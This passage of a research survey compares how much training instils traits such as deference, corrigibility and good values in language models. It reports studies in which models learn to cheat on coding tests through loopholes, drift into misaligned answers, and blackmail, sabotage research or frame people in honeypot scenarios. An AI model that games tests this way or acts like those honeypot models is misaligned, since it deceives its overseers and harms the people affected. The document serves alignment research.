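One remedy is to sample more answers per prompt. *sGPO* (2026) recommends about 1/p answers, enough to expect one success. For a trait that appears in 1% of answers, that means 100 answers per prompt, which raises the chance of at least one good answer from 8% with eight answers to 63%. Each step then looks far more effective, but it also requires more answers. With 8,000 answers in total, a developer would get about 77 useful prompts from 1,000 prompts with eight answers each, but only about 51 from 80 prompts with 100 answers each.

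DAPO discards any prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful prompts. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when the developers added this rule. Each step then uses the same number of useful prompts, but the number of answers sampled to find them varies. With eight answers per prompt, filling a batch of 512 takes about 53,000 answers at a starting success rate of 1% and about 4,300 at 30%. A low starting rate therefore increases the number of answers instead of the number of steps, so its effect isn't visible in a paper that reports only steps.

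Rare behaviour also rises slowly because GRPO usually limits how far one round can raise a token's probability, to about 1.2 times its old value, to keep training stable. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the limit hardly affects one at 90%. If a trait depended on a single token, such as the first word of an admission of error, going from 1% to 30% would take about 19 rounds. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, which would shorten this to 14. These figures are rough because the limit removes the incentive for larger rises but doesn't prevent them.

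Graded rewards help as well. If a second model scores each answer from 1 to 10, the eight answers rarely all get the same score, so training can favour a half-hearted admission of error over a flat denial before any answer fully shows the trait. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. When all eight answers are equally bad and their scores differ only because the grader is inconsistent, training gives that noise as much weight as a real difference.

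The simplest precaution when comparing deference with good values is to publish how often the model shows each trait before reinforcement learning. A developer could also use a few supervised examples to bring both traits to the same starting rate, and count those examples as part of the dose.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Instead of counting steps, researchers can measure how much the model has changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting one:

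KL = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. E is the average over prompts and over the trained model's answers. Researchers have the trained model answer prompts and measure how much more likely it was than the starting model to give each answer. The KL is zero if the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

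KL depends only on the two models, so it accounts for differences in learning rate and batch size, but it does not remove the effect of the trait's starting rate. Taking a trait from 1% to 90% of answers requires a KL of at least 3.8 nats, while taking it from 30% to 90% requires at least 0.8. These minimums are calculated from the KL formula for the case where nothing else about the answers changes. In practice, the style and length of the answers also change, which raises the KL without making the trait more common.

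#### The square-root rule

In early work at Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then used its scores as the reward. Across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the KL.

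They argue that when a model changes slightly, the reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, but KL changes in proportion to the square of that size. The reward should therefore follow the square root of KL as long as the model stays close to where it started. They also conjecture that the straight part of the line might mark where training only makes existing behaviours more common, and that a bend might mark where the model learns something new. If so, the shape of the line could help distinguish a disposition the model already had from one that training created.

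#### When more reward means less of the trait

The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training optimises too far for the stand-in. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, trained language models against the proxies, and measured both the proxy and gold scores during training.

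The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score is 1.5 at a KL of 5, peaks at 1.8 at a KL of 20, and is back down to 1.1 at a KL of 80. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

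Something similar could happen when a developer trains deference with an automatic grader. The score might keep climbing because the model has learned phrases the grader scores highly, even as the model accepts correction less often. Researchers should therefore have a different grader, or people, measure the response, and should keep testing after the training score has levelled off.

In the same experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Combined with the square-root rule, this suggests that reward should rise roughly in proportion to steps early in such a run, after the first few steps. The two findings come from different experiments, and the result would not hold for a run with a KL penalty.

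Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare methods. They tested best-of-n sampling, in which the untrained model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-1,000 moves the distribution of answers by only about 6 nats, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same improvement. Changes unrelated to the reward can raise KL a great deal, and KL can stay almost flat when a small, well-aimed change transforms behaviour.

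#### What later work has changed

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

The amount of preference data used to train the reward model is a second dose, which a count of steps leaves out. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. They saw no improvement from making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one, but a substantial improvement from using four times as many comparisons. They could not find a simple rule for the effect of more data.

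Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, KL)),

where M is the number of comparisons. Once KL exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting model cannot help, because the data don't contain enough information about which answers are better. The gain from extra data is small. Leaving aside how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 35%. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variance in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. However, Aouad and colleagues tested it with best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of answers, so it still needs testing in actual reinforcement-learning runs.

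All these results concern imperfect, learned rewards and models that stay fairly close to their starting point. DAPO's developers dropped the usual KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point, and they based the reward directly on whether the final answer was correct. The square-root rule may be a poor guide to such runs.

### Traits plotted against steps

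#### Two traits in one run

Bai and colleagues tracked helpfulness and harmlessness scores during one training run of a 52-billion-parameter model. The harmlessness score reached the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while the helpfulness score still had room to rise. Models from this stage gave exaggerated replies to sensitive questions, such as recommending professional help to anyone who expressed even slight unhappiness.

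Harmlessness appeared to take fewer steps. The researchers agree that it was probably easier to learn, because refusing is enough to score well, but they also attribute the result to how they collected the data. When workers compared two answers to a harmful request, they chose the more harmful one, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what makes an answer excellent. If workers had chosen the best answer, such as one that explained the problem and tried to change the person's mind, harmlessness might have taken many more steps. The team partly fixed the imbalance by using more helpfulness prompts, which changed both curves even though the traits were the same.

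#### Misconduct that follows cheating

Some traits appear during reinforcement learning without anyone rewarding them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this with four open models and programming tasks that had three known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail.

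The researchers taught the models about the loopholes in two ways. The first was a system prompt that described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most settings. The second was to train the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, and leave them out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to cheat this way, but neither GPT-OSS model did. All four learned when the researchers combined the documents with the prompt.

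Another experiment changed only the wording of the system prompt. The model learned to cheat with all six versions, soonest when asked to cheat and latest when told not to. This is most likely because the wording changed how often the model cheated at first, and when it cheated more often, there was more cheating for training to reinforce.

Misconduct elsewhere was much less consistent than cheating. The four document-trained runs that learned to cheat gave misaligned answers 5.7% to 12.8% of the time, averaged across the tests. Most of these answers came from one test, Frame Colleague, where two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model had misalignment rates of 65% and 39%. That model's comparison run, with the loopholes closed, had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. For all but one run, the researchers tested a single hand-picked checkpoint from just after cheating peaked, so it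 is unclear from these results whether misconduct rises with cheating or later.

Some longer runs had no single dose for a given level of cheating. The model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and then it learned to cheat again, more firmly than before. The curve therefore crosses the halfway level three times, and anyone who stopped the run during the collapse would probably think training had removed the habit.

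Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models directly for wrong answers, and misalignment rose more smoothly as training went on. Models that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, a difference that had not appeared in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more when it writes its own training answers. A safety-trained model may produce fewer bad answers for the reward to strengthen.

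#### Better starting points and more varied prompts

Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. One had previously had only general supervised training. The other three had first trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, and two of these had also trained on high-quality answers, either about avoiding harm or about the model's own values. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in acting admirably.

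In a run without this preparation, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and levelled off early. In this case, extra steps on the same prompts, however many, would probably not have made up for the missing preparation.

A second experiment changed the original prompts, which were mostly harmful requests in a simple chat. The researchers kept the requests but added more varied system prompts and definitions of software tools, which the model never needed for its answers. With some of these modified prompts in the mix, the model improved faster on the honeypot scenarios, in which the AI does use tools. The effect was small but statistically significant. The experiment does not separate the effects of the tools and the system prompts, but it shows that the same number of steps on the same requests can have a different effect on unfamiliar tests.

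#### Deference and honesty in the same mixture

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) uses a design from OpenAI that controls for the total amount of training. One model trained on 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data and 5% conversations in which it was rewarded for good traits. A second trained on only ordinary data with the same amount of compute. The fifteen traits included truthfulness and corrigibility, which is close to deference.

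On new conversations of the same kind, the average score was 0.607 with the trait data and 0.406 without it, and all seven traits tested improved. The model also did better on 44 of 53 independent tests. When the 5% came entirely from conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

A fairly small share of trait data in reinforcement learning is therefore enough to improve corrigibility, but the experiment doesn't show how much data corrigibility would need on its own. The model was trained on all fifteen traits together, and practice in truthfulness may have helped it accept correction. The experiment also tested only one share of trait data above zero, so the results don't show whether 1% would have been enough.

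Even the 5% is hard to interpret. Suppose the trait prompts nearly always produce answers with different scores, while 60% of the ordinary prompts produce answers that all score the same. Under GRPO, the trait prompts would then make up about 11% of the prompts that change the model. That share would be a better unit, and developers can record it during training with little effort.

### Supervised and reinforcement doses for one trait

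Comparisons between supervised training and reinforcement learning seldom match the doses. Kutasov and colleagues mention that training on the same honeypot prompts had similar effects with both methods, but they mostly used supervised training because it was quicker to repeat. In contrast, Baines, Bostock and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) that a midtrained motive had a much weaker effect on behaviour when they replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

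*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised training largely sets a model's values, and that later training on common sets of preference pairs barely changes them because the better and worse answers in those pairs express similar values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed more in the values they expressed, the model's values did shift. A large number of pairs can therefore be a dose of nearly zero for a particular value, much like a group of eight answers with equal rewards.

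To compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fairly, researchers could count every answer that the model writes and the grader scores. If a model shows a trait in 1% of its answers, collecting 300 good ones for supervised fine-tuning takes about 30,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning could use 30,000 as well. The comparison changes if people or a stronger model write the 300 examples, because supervised fine-tuning then no longer depends on how often the model already shows the trait. If the model almost never shows it, those 300 examples may instil the trait where reinforcement learning alone could not.

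## Why can a small dataset do the work of a much larger one?

In experiments at Anthropic, training on 3 million tokens of advice to users reduced a Claude model's misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test. Because the amounts can differ this much for the same trait, the number of tokens is little guide to the trait unless one also knows how the developers made the data.

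### Three million tokens against 85 million

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on honeypots that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They used a judge model to select transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but training on these had only a modest effect. The training worked even less well when they selected transcripts with the model that scores answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. They suspect that this scoring model was a poor judge of conduct in such situations.

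Training on the transcripts may have had so little effect because they were close to what the model already wrote. The model resisted most of the time before training, and imitating its own ordinary answers would change it only slightly.

To get better answers, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote the transcripts, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still turned down the unethical option in every transcript, but it more often discussed its values instead of ignoring the temptation. With the best instruction, the same amount of training worked far better, and 85 million tokens of these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

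In the most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and asks what to do, and nothing tempts the assistant itself. One user, a security architect for a power grid, wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because the staff can't keep up with attacks. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs with the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The assistant only talks in these transcripts, whereas in the honeypots it acts on its own with software tools.

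| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct, average of three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on advice took 28 times fewer tokens to reach the 1% level and at least ten times fewer to reach the 3% level, since 3 million tokens of advice were enough to do better than 3%. Neither ratio is exact. The team reports only one size of advice dataset, so a smaller one might have done as well, and the test could not reliably distinguish 1% from 2%.

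A count of training tokens also leaves out the work that went into each answer. Claude took a section of Anthropic's constitution, invented a scenario, drafted the user's message and revised it. It then answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. When the researchers didn't have Claude revise the user's message, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full procedure. When they didn't have it rewrite the answer, the rate was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. A developer who had tried only the version without rewritten answers would probably have concluded that advice data doesn't work.

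Training on the advice data also worked better in situations unlike the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, the model trained on that data had the best overall score for misconduct among the experimental models, ahead of the one trained on 85 million tokens of honeypots. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmails, but it misbehaves much more often in situations far from its training than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

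All of these figures come from one laboratory's models, tests and constitution. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used two sizes of Claude, and they warn that details they did not document may matter for other developers. A model that scores low on the honeypots can also still fail in other ways. Anthropic has since found concerning behaviour by exploring a wider range of simulated deployments.

### Reasons, variety or character

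Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. The same action can have many motives. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may care about honesty, expect to get caught, or have no interest in what the blackmail would achieve. A stated reason rules out most of these motives and also shows how to act when the temptation is different.

Variety could also explain why the smaller dataset is enough. The advice covers many kinds of problem drawn from the constitution, while the honeypots all share one structure, so more honeypots may add little after the first thousand. Another possibility is that thoughtful answers change the model's picture of the character it plays. If it learns to portray Claude as someone who cares about right and wrong, it can infer that Claude doesn't blackmail people.

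These explanations make different predictions about what would happen if somebody altered the advice data while keeping its total length the same.

| Change to the advice data | If reasons do the work | If variety does the work | If character does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recommendations, replace ethical reasons with practical ones | Much weaker | About the same | Weaker |
| Use a tenth of the dilemmas, with ten differently worded answers to each | About the same | Much weaker | About the same |
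| Keep the reasoning, but present it as the words of a human adviser | About the same | About the same | Much weaker |

Existing evidence covers only parts of this table. The advice set without rewritten answers covered the same range of dilemmas but left misconduct at 19%, so a variety of situations can't be the whole explanation. That result doesn't separate the effect of reasons from that of character, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution improves both its arguments and the impression it gives of the speaker.

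#### A sentence about boxes

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) shows that the effect of stated reasons also appears in much smaller models. The researchers used a deliberately trivial habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other things, such as gifts. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of these answers. When every training answer also contained a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. The rate stayed just as high when the researchers switched off direct training on the box itself, so the sentence alone could extend the habit to new subjects.

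However, irrelevant sentences also helped. When the training answers said only that the question was one of a larger set of problems, the model boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. With other irrelevant sentences, the figure was as low as 21.5%. Depending on the sentence, between an eighth and three fifths of the improvement did not require any mention of boxes. The researchers cannot explain this. The stated "reason" was also only a general policy, with no argument for boxing anything, so it is a poor substitute for ethical reasoning.

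Their experiments on concern for animals and on self-preservation come closer to the first row of the table. A stronger model wrote answers with reasons specific to the trait, and the researchers made a second version that made the same recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons. The trait-specific reasons produced a stronger trait in both cases. Both versions contained reasons, so the content of the reasons must have mattered as well as their presence. But the self-preservation answers with trait-specific reasons also mentioned the model's own stake in continuing to run, so character could also explain that result.

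#### Descriptions of who the model is

In one honeypot test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct therefore seems to depend on the Claude character, as we would expect if the character explanation is right.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide further support in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to be moderately cautious with money and other resources, turning down long shots but still accepting good bets. They wrote twelve versions of a short character description and trained four models on each. During training, the model answered open-ended questions about risky decisions, while a frozen copy of the model that could see the description served as the teacher. Statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than procedures for particular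 situations. Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the result worse.

This suggests that describing the character can teach a model more than adding detail about what to do. But the identity statements may have worked better partly because they were broader. A procedure that begins "whenever a decision touches my resources" applies to fewer situations than a general statement.

### Training on documents instead of conversations

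If a model's picture of its own character matters, it should be possible to improve its conduct by training it on text that doesn't show it acting. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by midtraining base models on synthetic documents, then giving them a small amount of general chat training. About 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that live up to the constitution significantly reduced misconduct on the honeypots, though none of the stories were written to target blackmail. A large collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice experiments started from a rate of 22% because they used a different starting model and test, so the two reductions can't be compared directly.

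The format also mattered. When the researchers turned each document into a question and answer with the same content, the model recalled the constitution less well. They suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas training on a chat transcript in which an assistant makes unfamiliar claims might teach the model to make things up.

They also compared document collections of different sizes, and the blackmail rate kept falling up to about 350 million tokens. But the smaller collections were not random subsets of the larger ones and had slightly different mixes of documents. The team doesn't expect this to have affected the results noticeably. However, one change to the recipe for the advice data cut misconduct from 19% to 1%, so some of the fall in blackmail may be due to the mix of documents rather than the number of tokens.

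#### Good documents and bad ones

Results from outside Anthropic are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of documents describing AIs that choose the right action, another trained on a similar amount about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, but no safety training.

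On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In ordinary chat, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

A model that had formed its character from these documents should have behaved worse after training on the ones about bad AIs. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make questions of alignment more salient to the model. This doesn't refute the Anthropic results, since those documents described Claude itself and its constitution in detail. But a fall in misconduct after document training isn't enough to show that the model has adopted the character in the documents. Showing that also requires a control with bad documents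 on the same topics.

Another way to test document training is to describe a whole set of rules but demonstrate only some of them afterwards. Baines and colleagues invented a charter for AI systems that assign crews to trading voyages. Their documents covered all seven clauses, and later fine-tuning demonstrated five. In a model with about 110 billion parameters, the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed an AI following those two clauses with the same amount of text merely describing them. Part of the benefit of documents therefore seems to come from demonstrations inside them. (A small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data could also override what the documents had taught.)

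Training on documents about a trait may help the trait last. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two published versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both had been fine-tuned on answers that reflect a philosophy of impermanence, which had sharply reduced harmful actions in test scenarios. One had first been trained on documents about that philosophy. After further training on harmless, unrelated examples, the version trained on documents lost up to 39% of its improvement, while the other lost up to 88%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large. Two methods that look equally good at first may therefore need very different amounts of training if the trait has to survive later fine-tuning.

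### When more data does less

A small dataset can also match a larger one because the larger one exceeds the size that works best. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents describing AIs that behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode, which the researchers marked with a new token. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky advice in that mode and tested whether it behaved well outside it.

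With 10 million tokens of documents, the method had little effect. With 300 million, the model gave misaligned answers to 26% of questions like those in the fine-tuning data and 19% of others. With 1.8 billion, the figures were back up to 38% and 26%. The researchers drew all nine training sets from the same pool, so a change in the kind of document can't explain the reversal. They also trained an earlier model on a different 300 million tokens, and its figures were 21% and 17%. The difference between the two 300-million-token runs gives a rough idea of how much results vary, and the rise at 1.8 billion tokens is larger.

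O'Brien and colleagues suggest that after a model has trained on enough documents, the descriptions of bad behaviour stand out more than the condition attached to them. If so, documents that show only good behaviour might avoid this problem. The Anthropic results fit that idea, but they stop at 350 million tokens, so they can't rule out a reversal with larger datasets.

Misalignment also fell when the documents described quarantine modes in which the AI talked constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaved no differently at all. On questions unlike the fine-tuning data, these documents reduced misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. As with the irrelevant sentence in the boxing experiment, content with no direct bearing on the trait produced a good part of the effect. Anyone who measured a dose against a model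 given no documents would attribute the whole reduction to the subject matter.

Variety in the documents affected the consistency of results across runs more than the average result. In a separate set of reinforcement-learning runs, the team compared three collections of documents, one each about risky advice, rogue AIs and misuse, with an equal mixture of all three. Only the mixture kept misalignment near its lowest level in every run. The team notes that this could be because the mixture covered more kinds of bad conduct or because its documents were more diverse.

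Dhoot and colleagues found the opposite pattern, a threshold, when they tracked caution during training. Both Gemma models changed little over roughly the first 2 million tokens and then improved sharply. The two Qwen models started higher, improved early and levelled off. A researcher who stopped after a million tokens would have concluded that Gemma was harder to train, but by the end both Gemma models had nearly matched their teachers and the Qwen models had not.

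Some models may have a threshold above any amount of data that researchers have tried. Baines and colleagues also midtrained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1, 5 and 50 million tokens, and its behaviour didn't change at any of them. That model's threshold should be recorded as "more than 50 million tokens", and the figure applies only to the kind of document they used.

### Giving each trait an equal search

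The amount of training needed therefore depends on the trait, the model and the recipe together. If a team reports that deference takes 3 million tokens and good values take 85 million, the gap could be due entirely to the choice of dataset, since two of Anthropic's datasets for a single trait differed by that much. To compare the traits, researchers would need to search equally hard for the best recipe for each.

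If a team tries more recipes for one trait than for another, the first can seem much easier to instil even when it isn't. Suppose two traits are equally easy to instil, and the dose each needs varies between recipes, typically by a factor of three in either direction. A team tries 20 recipes for one trait and 2 for the other, and reports the lowest dose that worked for each. If the logarithms of the doses follow a normal distribution, the first trait will typically seem about four times easier. The spread in this example is invented, but it is small compared with the 28-fold saving at Anthropic.

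The way data and settings are chosen already complicates published comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues chose the amount and type of data for a model with 120 billion parameters, then used the same settings for models with 30 billion and 550 billion. The method worked well on the first model, inconsistently on the smaller one and with mixed results on the larger. These results don't show whether the other two models are harder to train or need their own settings. Dhoot and colleagues compared the best of their twelve character descriptions with three other training methods. On unfamiliar forms of the test, the best description scored 0.90 and 0.95 on the two Qwen models, while the other methods scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Picking the best of twelve probably widened this gap, but can't easily explain all of it.

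An equal search would give each trait the same number of candidate datasets and training runs, and the same computing budget for writing and revising the data. The researchers should choose the best recipe on one set of questions and measure its dose on another. They should also plot the smallest dose found so far against the number of recipes tried. If that line is still falling for a trait when the budget runs out, the smallest dose found is only an upper bound on the dose that trait needs.

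The search also needs the same limit on side effects for every trait. When de la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 rewrite the training answers, the student model showed the traits more strongly than when it rewrote the answers itself, but it did worse on a test of difficult science questions. A team that accepted this loss for one trait but not for another would make the first seem easier to instil.

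Even equal budgets don't remove the advantage of earlier work. Developers have spent years improving data for harmlessness, and a new search can start from their best recipes. Deference has no comparable stock of tested datasets, so the same number of new attempts would probably produce a dataset further from the best one possible. A partial remedy is to prepare the data for both traits in the same way, for instance by rewriting every answer to fit a written description of the trait. This controls for the quality of the writing, though the procedure may suit one trait better.

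## Can two traits be compared when one is harder to specify?

One trait may seem to need more training than another only because it is harder to specify. A specification is whatever defines the trait for training, such as a written rule, a set of labels or a reward. "Stop when the operator tells you to" fits in one sentence, and two people reading the same transcript will usually agree on whether the model obeyed. "Treat people fairly" needs much more explanation, and the two readers may still disagree. If fairness took more examples to instil, the reason could be that models learn it more slowly or that the examples specified it poorly.

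### Four things that make a trait hard to specify

A trait can be hard to specify because its rule is long, because people disagree about how to apply it, because it has many exceptions, or because the model knows little about the concept. Researchers can measure each of these separately.

For length, a word count isn't enough, since anyone can write a short rule that is too vague to use. A better measure is the shortest written instruction that lets new labellers reach the developer's own verdict on, say, 90% of a fixed set of cases. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give an idea of how much length should matter. They consider a learner that has to find the right rule in a list of N candidates. If the labels contain no errors, the learner can pick any rule that fits

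m = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ)

random examples. Here ε is the share of cases the chosen rule may get wrong, and δ is the acceptable risk of doing worse because of an unlucky sample. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, a list of 1,000 rules requires about 99 examples and a list of a million requires about 168. A rule that consists of ten yes-or-no choices has about 1,000 possible versions, and one with twenty choices has about a million. Doubling the length of the rule therefore takes only 1.7 times as many examples. But the learner in this proof starts with no idea which rule is more likely, whereas a language model has already processed a great deal of text about fairness.

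To measure disagreement, two labellers judge the same answers without conferring. The raw rate of agreement can mislead when most answers are good. Two labellers who each approved 90% of answers at random would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two labellers actually agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be only 0.5. The disagreement rate also gives an estimate of the error rate. If each labeller independently mislabels a random fraction n of the answers, they disagree on a fraction 2n(1 − n). Disagreement on 9.5% of answers then implies an error rate of 5%, and disagreement on 32% implies 20%.

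Exceptions take more work to count. A researcher can write the rule in one sentence, apply it literally to several hundred realistic cases, and record how often the developer would overrule the result. They can then add exceptions, starting with the most common, until the developer would overrule fewer than, say, 2% of cases. Rare exceptions need extra examples written on purpose, because a random set of 1,000 will contain about two instances of an exception that applies to one case in 500.

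Prior knowledge is the easiest to test. Before training a model on the trait, researchers put the rule in its system prompt and compare its answers with those it gives without the rule. A large improvement means the model already understands the concept well enough to apply it. This measure overlaps with length, because a reader who knows what fairness is needs a shorter rule. The same people, or the same model, should therefore read the rules for both traits.

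### What random labelling errors cost

Angluin and Laird's main result concerns labels that are sometimes wrong. They give the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The official occasionally misses a hidden stash, or finds contraband that someone else slipped into an innocent person's luggage. Angluin and Laird assume that each label independently has the same chance n of being wrong, and that n is below one half.

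The right rule then disagrees with the labels on a share n of the examples. A rule that is wrong on a share d of all cases disagrees with them more often, on

d(1 − n) + (1 − d)n = n + d(1 − 2n).

Suppose a rule is wrong on 10% of cases. If 5% of labels are wrong, the rule disagrees with 14% of the labels and the right rule disagrees with 5%. If 20% of labels are wrong, the figures are 26% and 20%, so the gap between the two rules shrinks from 9 points to 6. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the number that is sufficient grows as 1/(1 − 2n)², where n is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

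| Labels that are wrong | Examples needed, relative to labels with hardly any errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 20% | 2.78 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Raising the share of wrong labels from 5% to 20% multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.25. If labellers made mistakes on 5% of the examples for deference and 20% of those for good values, good values could appear to need more than twice as much training even if models learned both equally fast. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gives a number of examples guaranteed to be enough for a learner that searches the whole list of rules for the one that fits best, and fine-tuning a language model doesn't work that way.

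Developers can also reduce the number of examples by paying for more labels on each one. If three people label each example and the majority decides, an individual error rate of 20% becomes a majority error rate of 10.4%, and the factor drops from 2.78 to 1.59. Instilling the trait then takes 43% fewer examples but about 70% more labels, because each example needs three. Counting only examples would therefore make the trait look easier to instil. When new prompts are cheap, it costs less to label more examples once each.

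### Mistakes that labellers share

The formula fails when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a developer wants a model to give honest feedback on essays, and 80% of the essays in the training set deserve praise. The labellers dislike harsh answers, so they approve of praise for the other 20% as well. The rule "praise every essay" then fits all the labels, while "give honest feedback" fits only 80% of them. With ten examples, there is an 11% chance that every essay deserves praise, in which case the labels fit both rules. With 50 examples, that chance falls to about one in 70,000, so more data strengthens the evidence for the wrong rule.

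Sadasivan's first judge made a mistake of this kind when it credited cautious phrases whether or not caution was appropriate. Angluin and Laird also cite a proof by Kearns and Li about the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the errors. For a very wide range of rules, no learner can then guarantee an error rate lower than that of its examples, however many it has. With 20% errors of this kind, a developer could not be sure of learning a rule that is right on more than 80% of cases. A prejudice that all labellers share is closer to this case than to the random errors in the formula, even though labellers are seldom adversaries.

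Kappa measures agreement between labellers, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share. Finding one takes an outside standard, such as an expert's review of a sample. When labellers disagree, having each of them label the same answers again a few weeks later helps to show why, because most careless slips will change while firm opinions stay the same. If two labellers are each consistent but still disagree, they are applying different rules, and pooling their labels trains the model on a mixture of both.

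For good values there may be no such standard. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, propose using a citizens' assembly instead. They simulated one with profiles drawn from US census data, collected its members' preferences, and trained a model to match them. They report that this reduced the model's political bias and carried over to new scenarios. An assembly gives labellers a definite target without requiring everyone to agree on what is right. But an assembly drawn from another country would produce a different target, and matching either would show only that the model had learned that assembly's values.

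### A trait defined by a formula

Dhoot and colleagues avoided disagreement between labellers by defining their trait mathematically. Their reason for wanting cautious AI agents was that people might be able to make deals with them. If an agent had bad aims but disliked risk, a modest and reliable payment could persuade it to cooperate, when a bolder agent would gamble on rebelling. They valued a gain or loss of x dollars at

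u(x) = −e^(−αx), with α = 0.01 per dollar.

Under this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so the agent should take the flip over a certain $37 but not over a certain $39. It should also take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5. The formula gives the right answer to any choice between gambles with known odds, so nobody has to judge the test answers.

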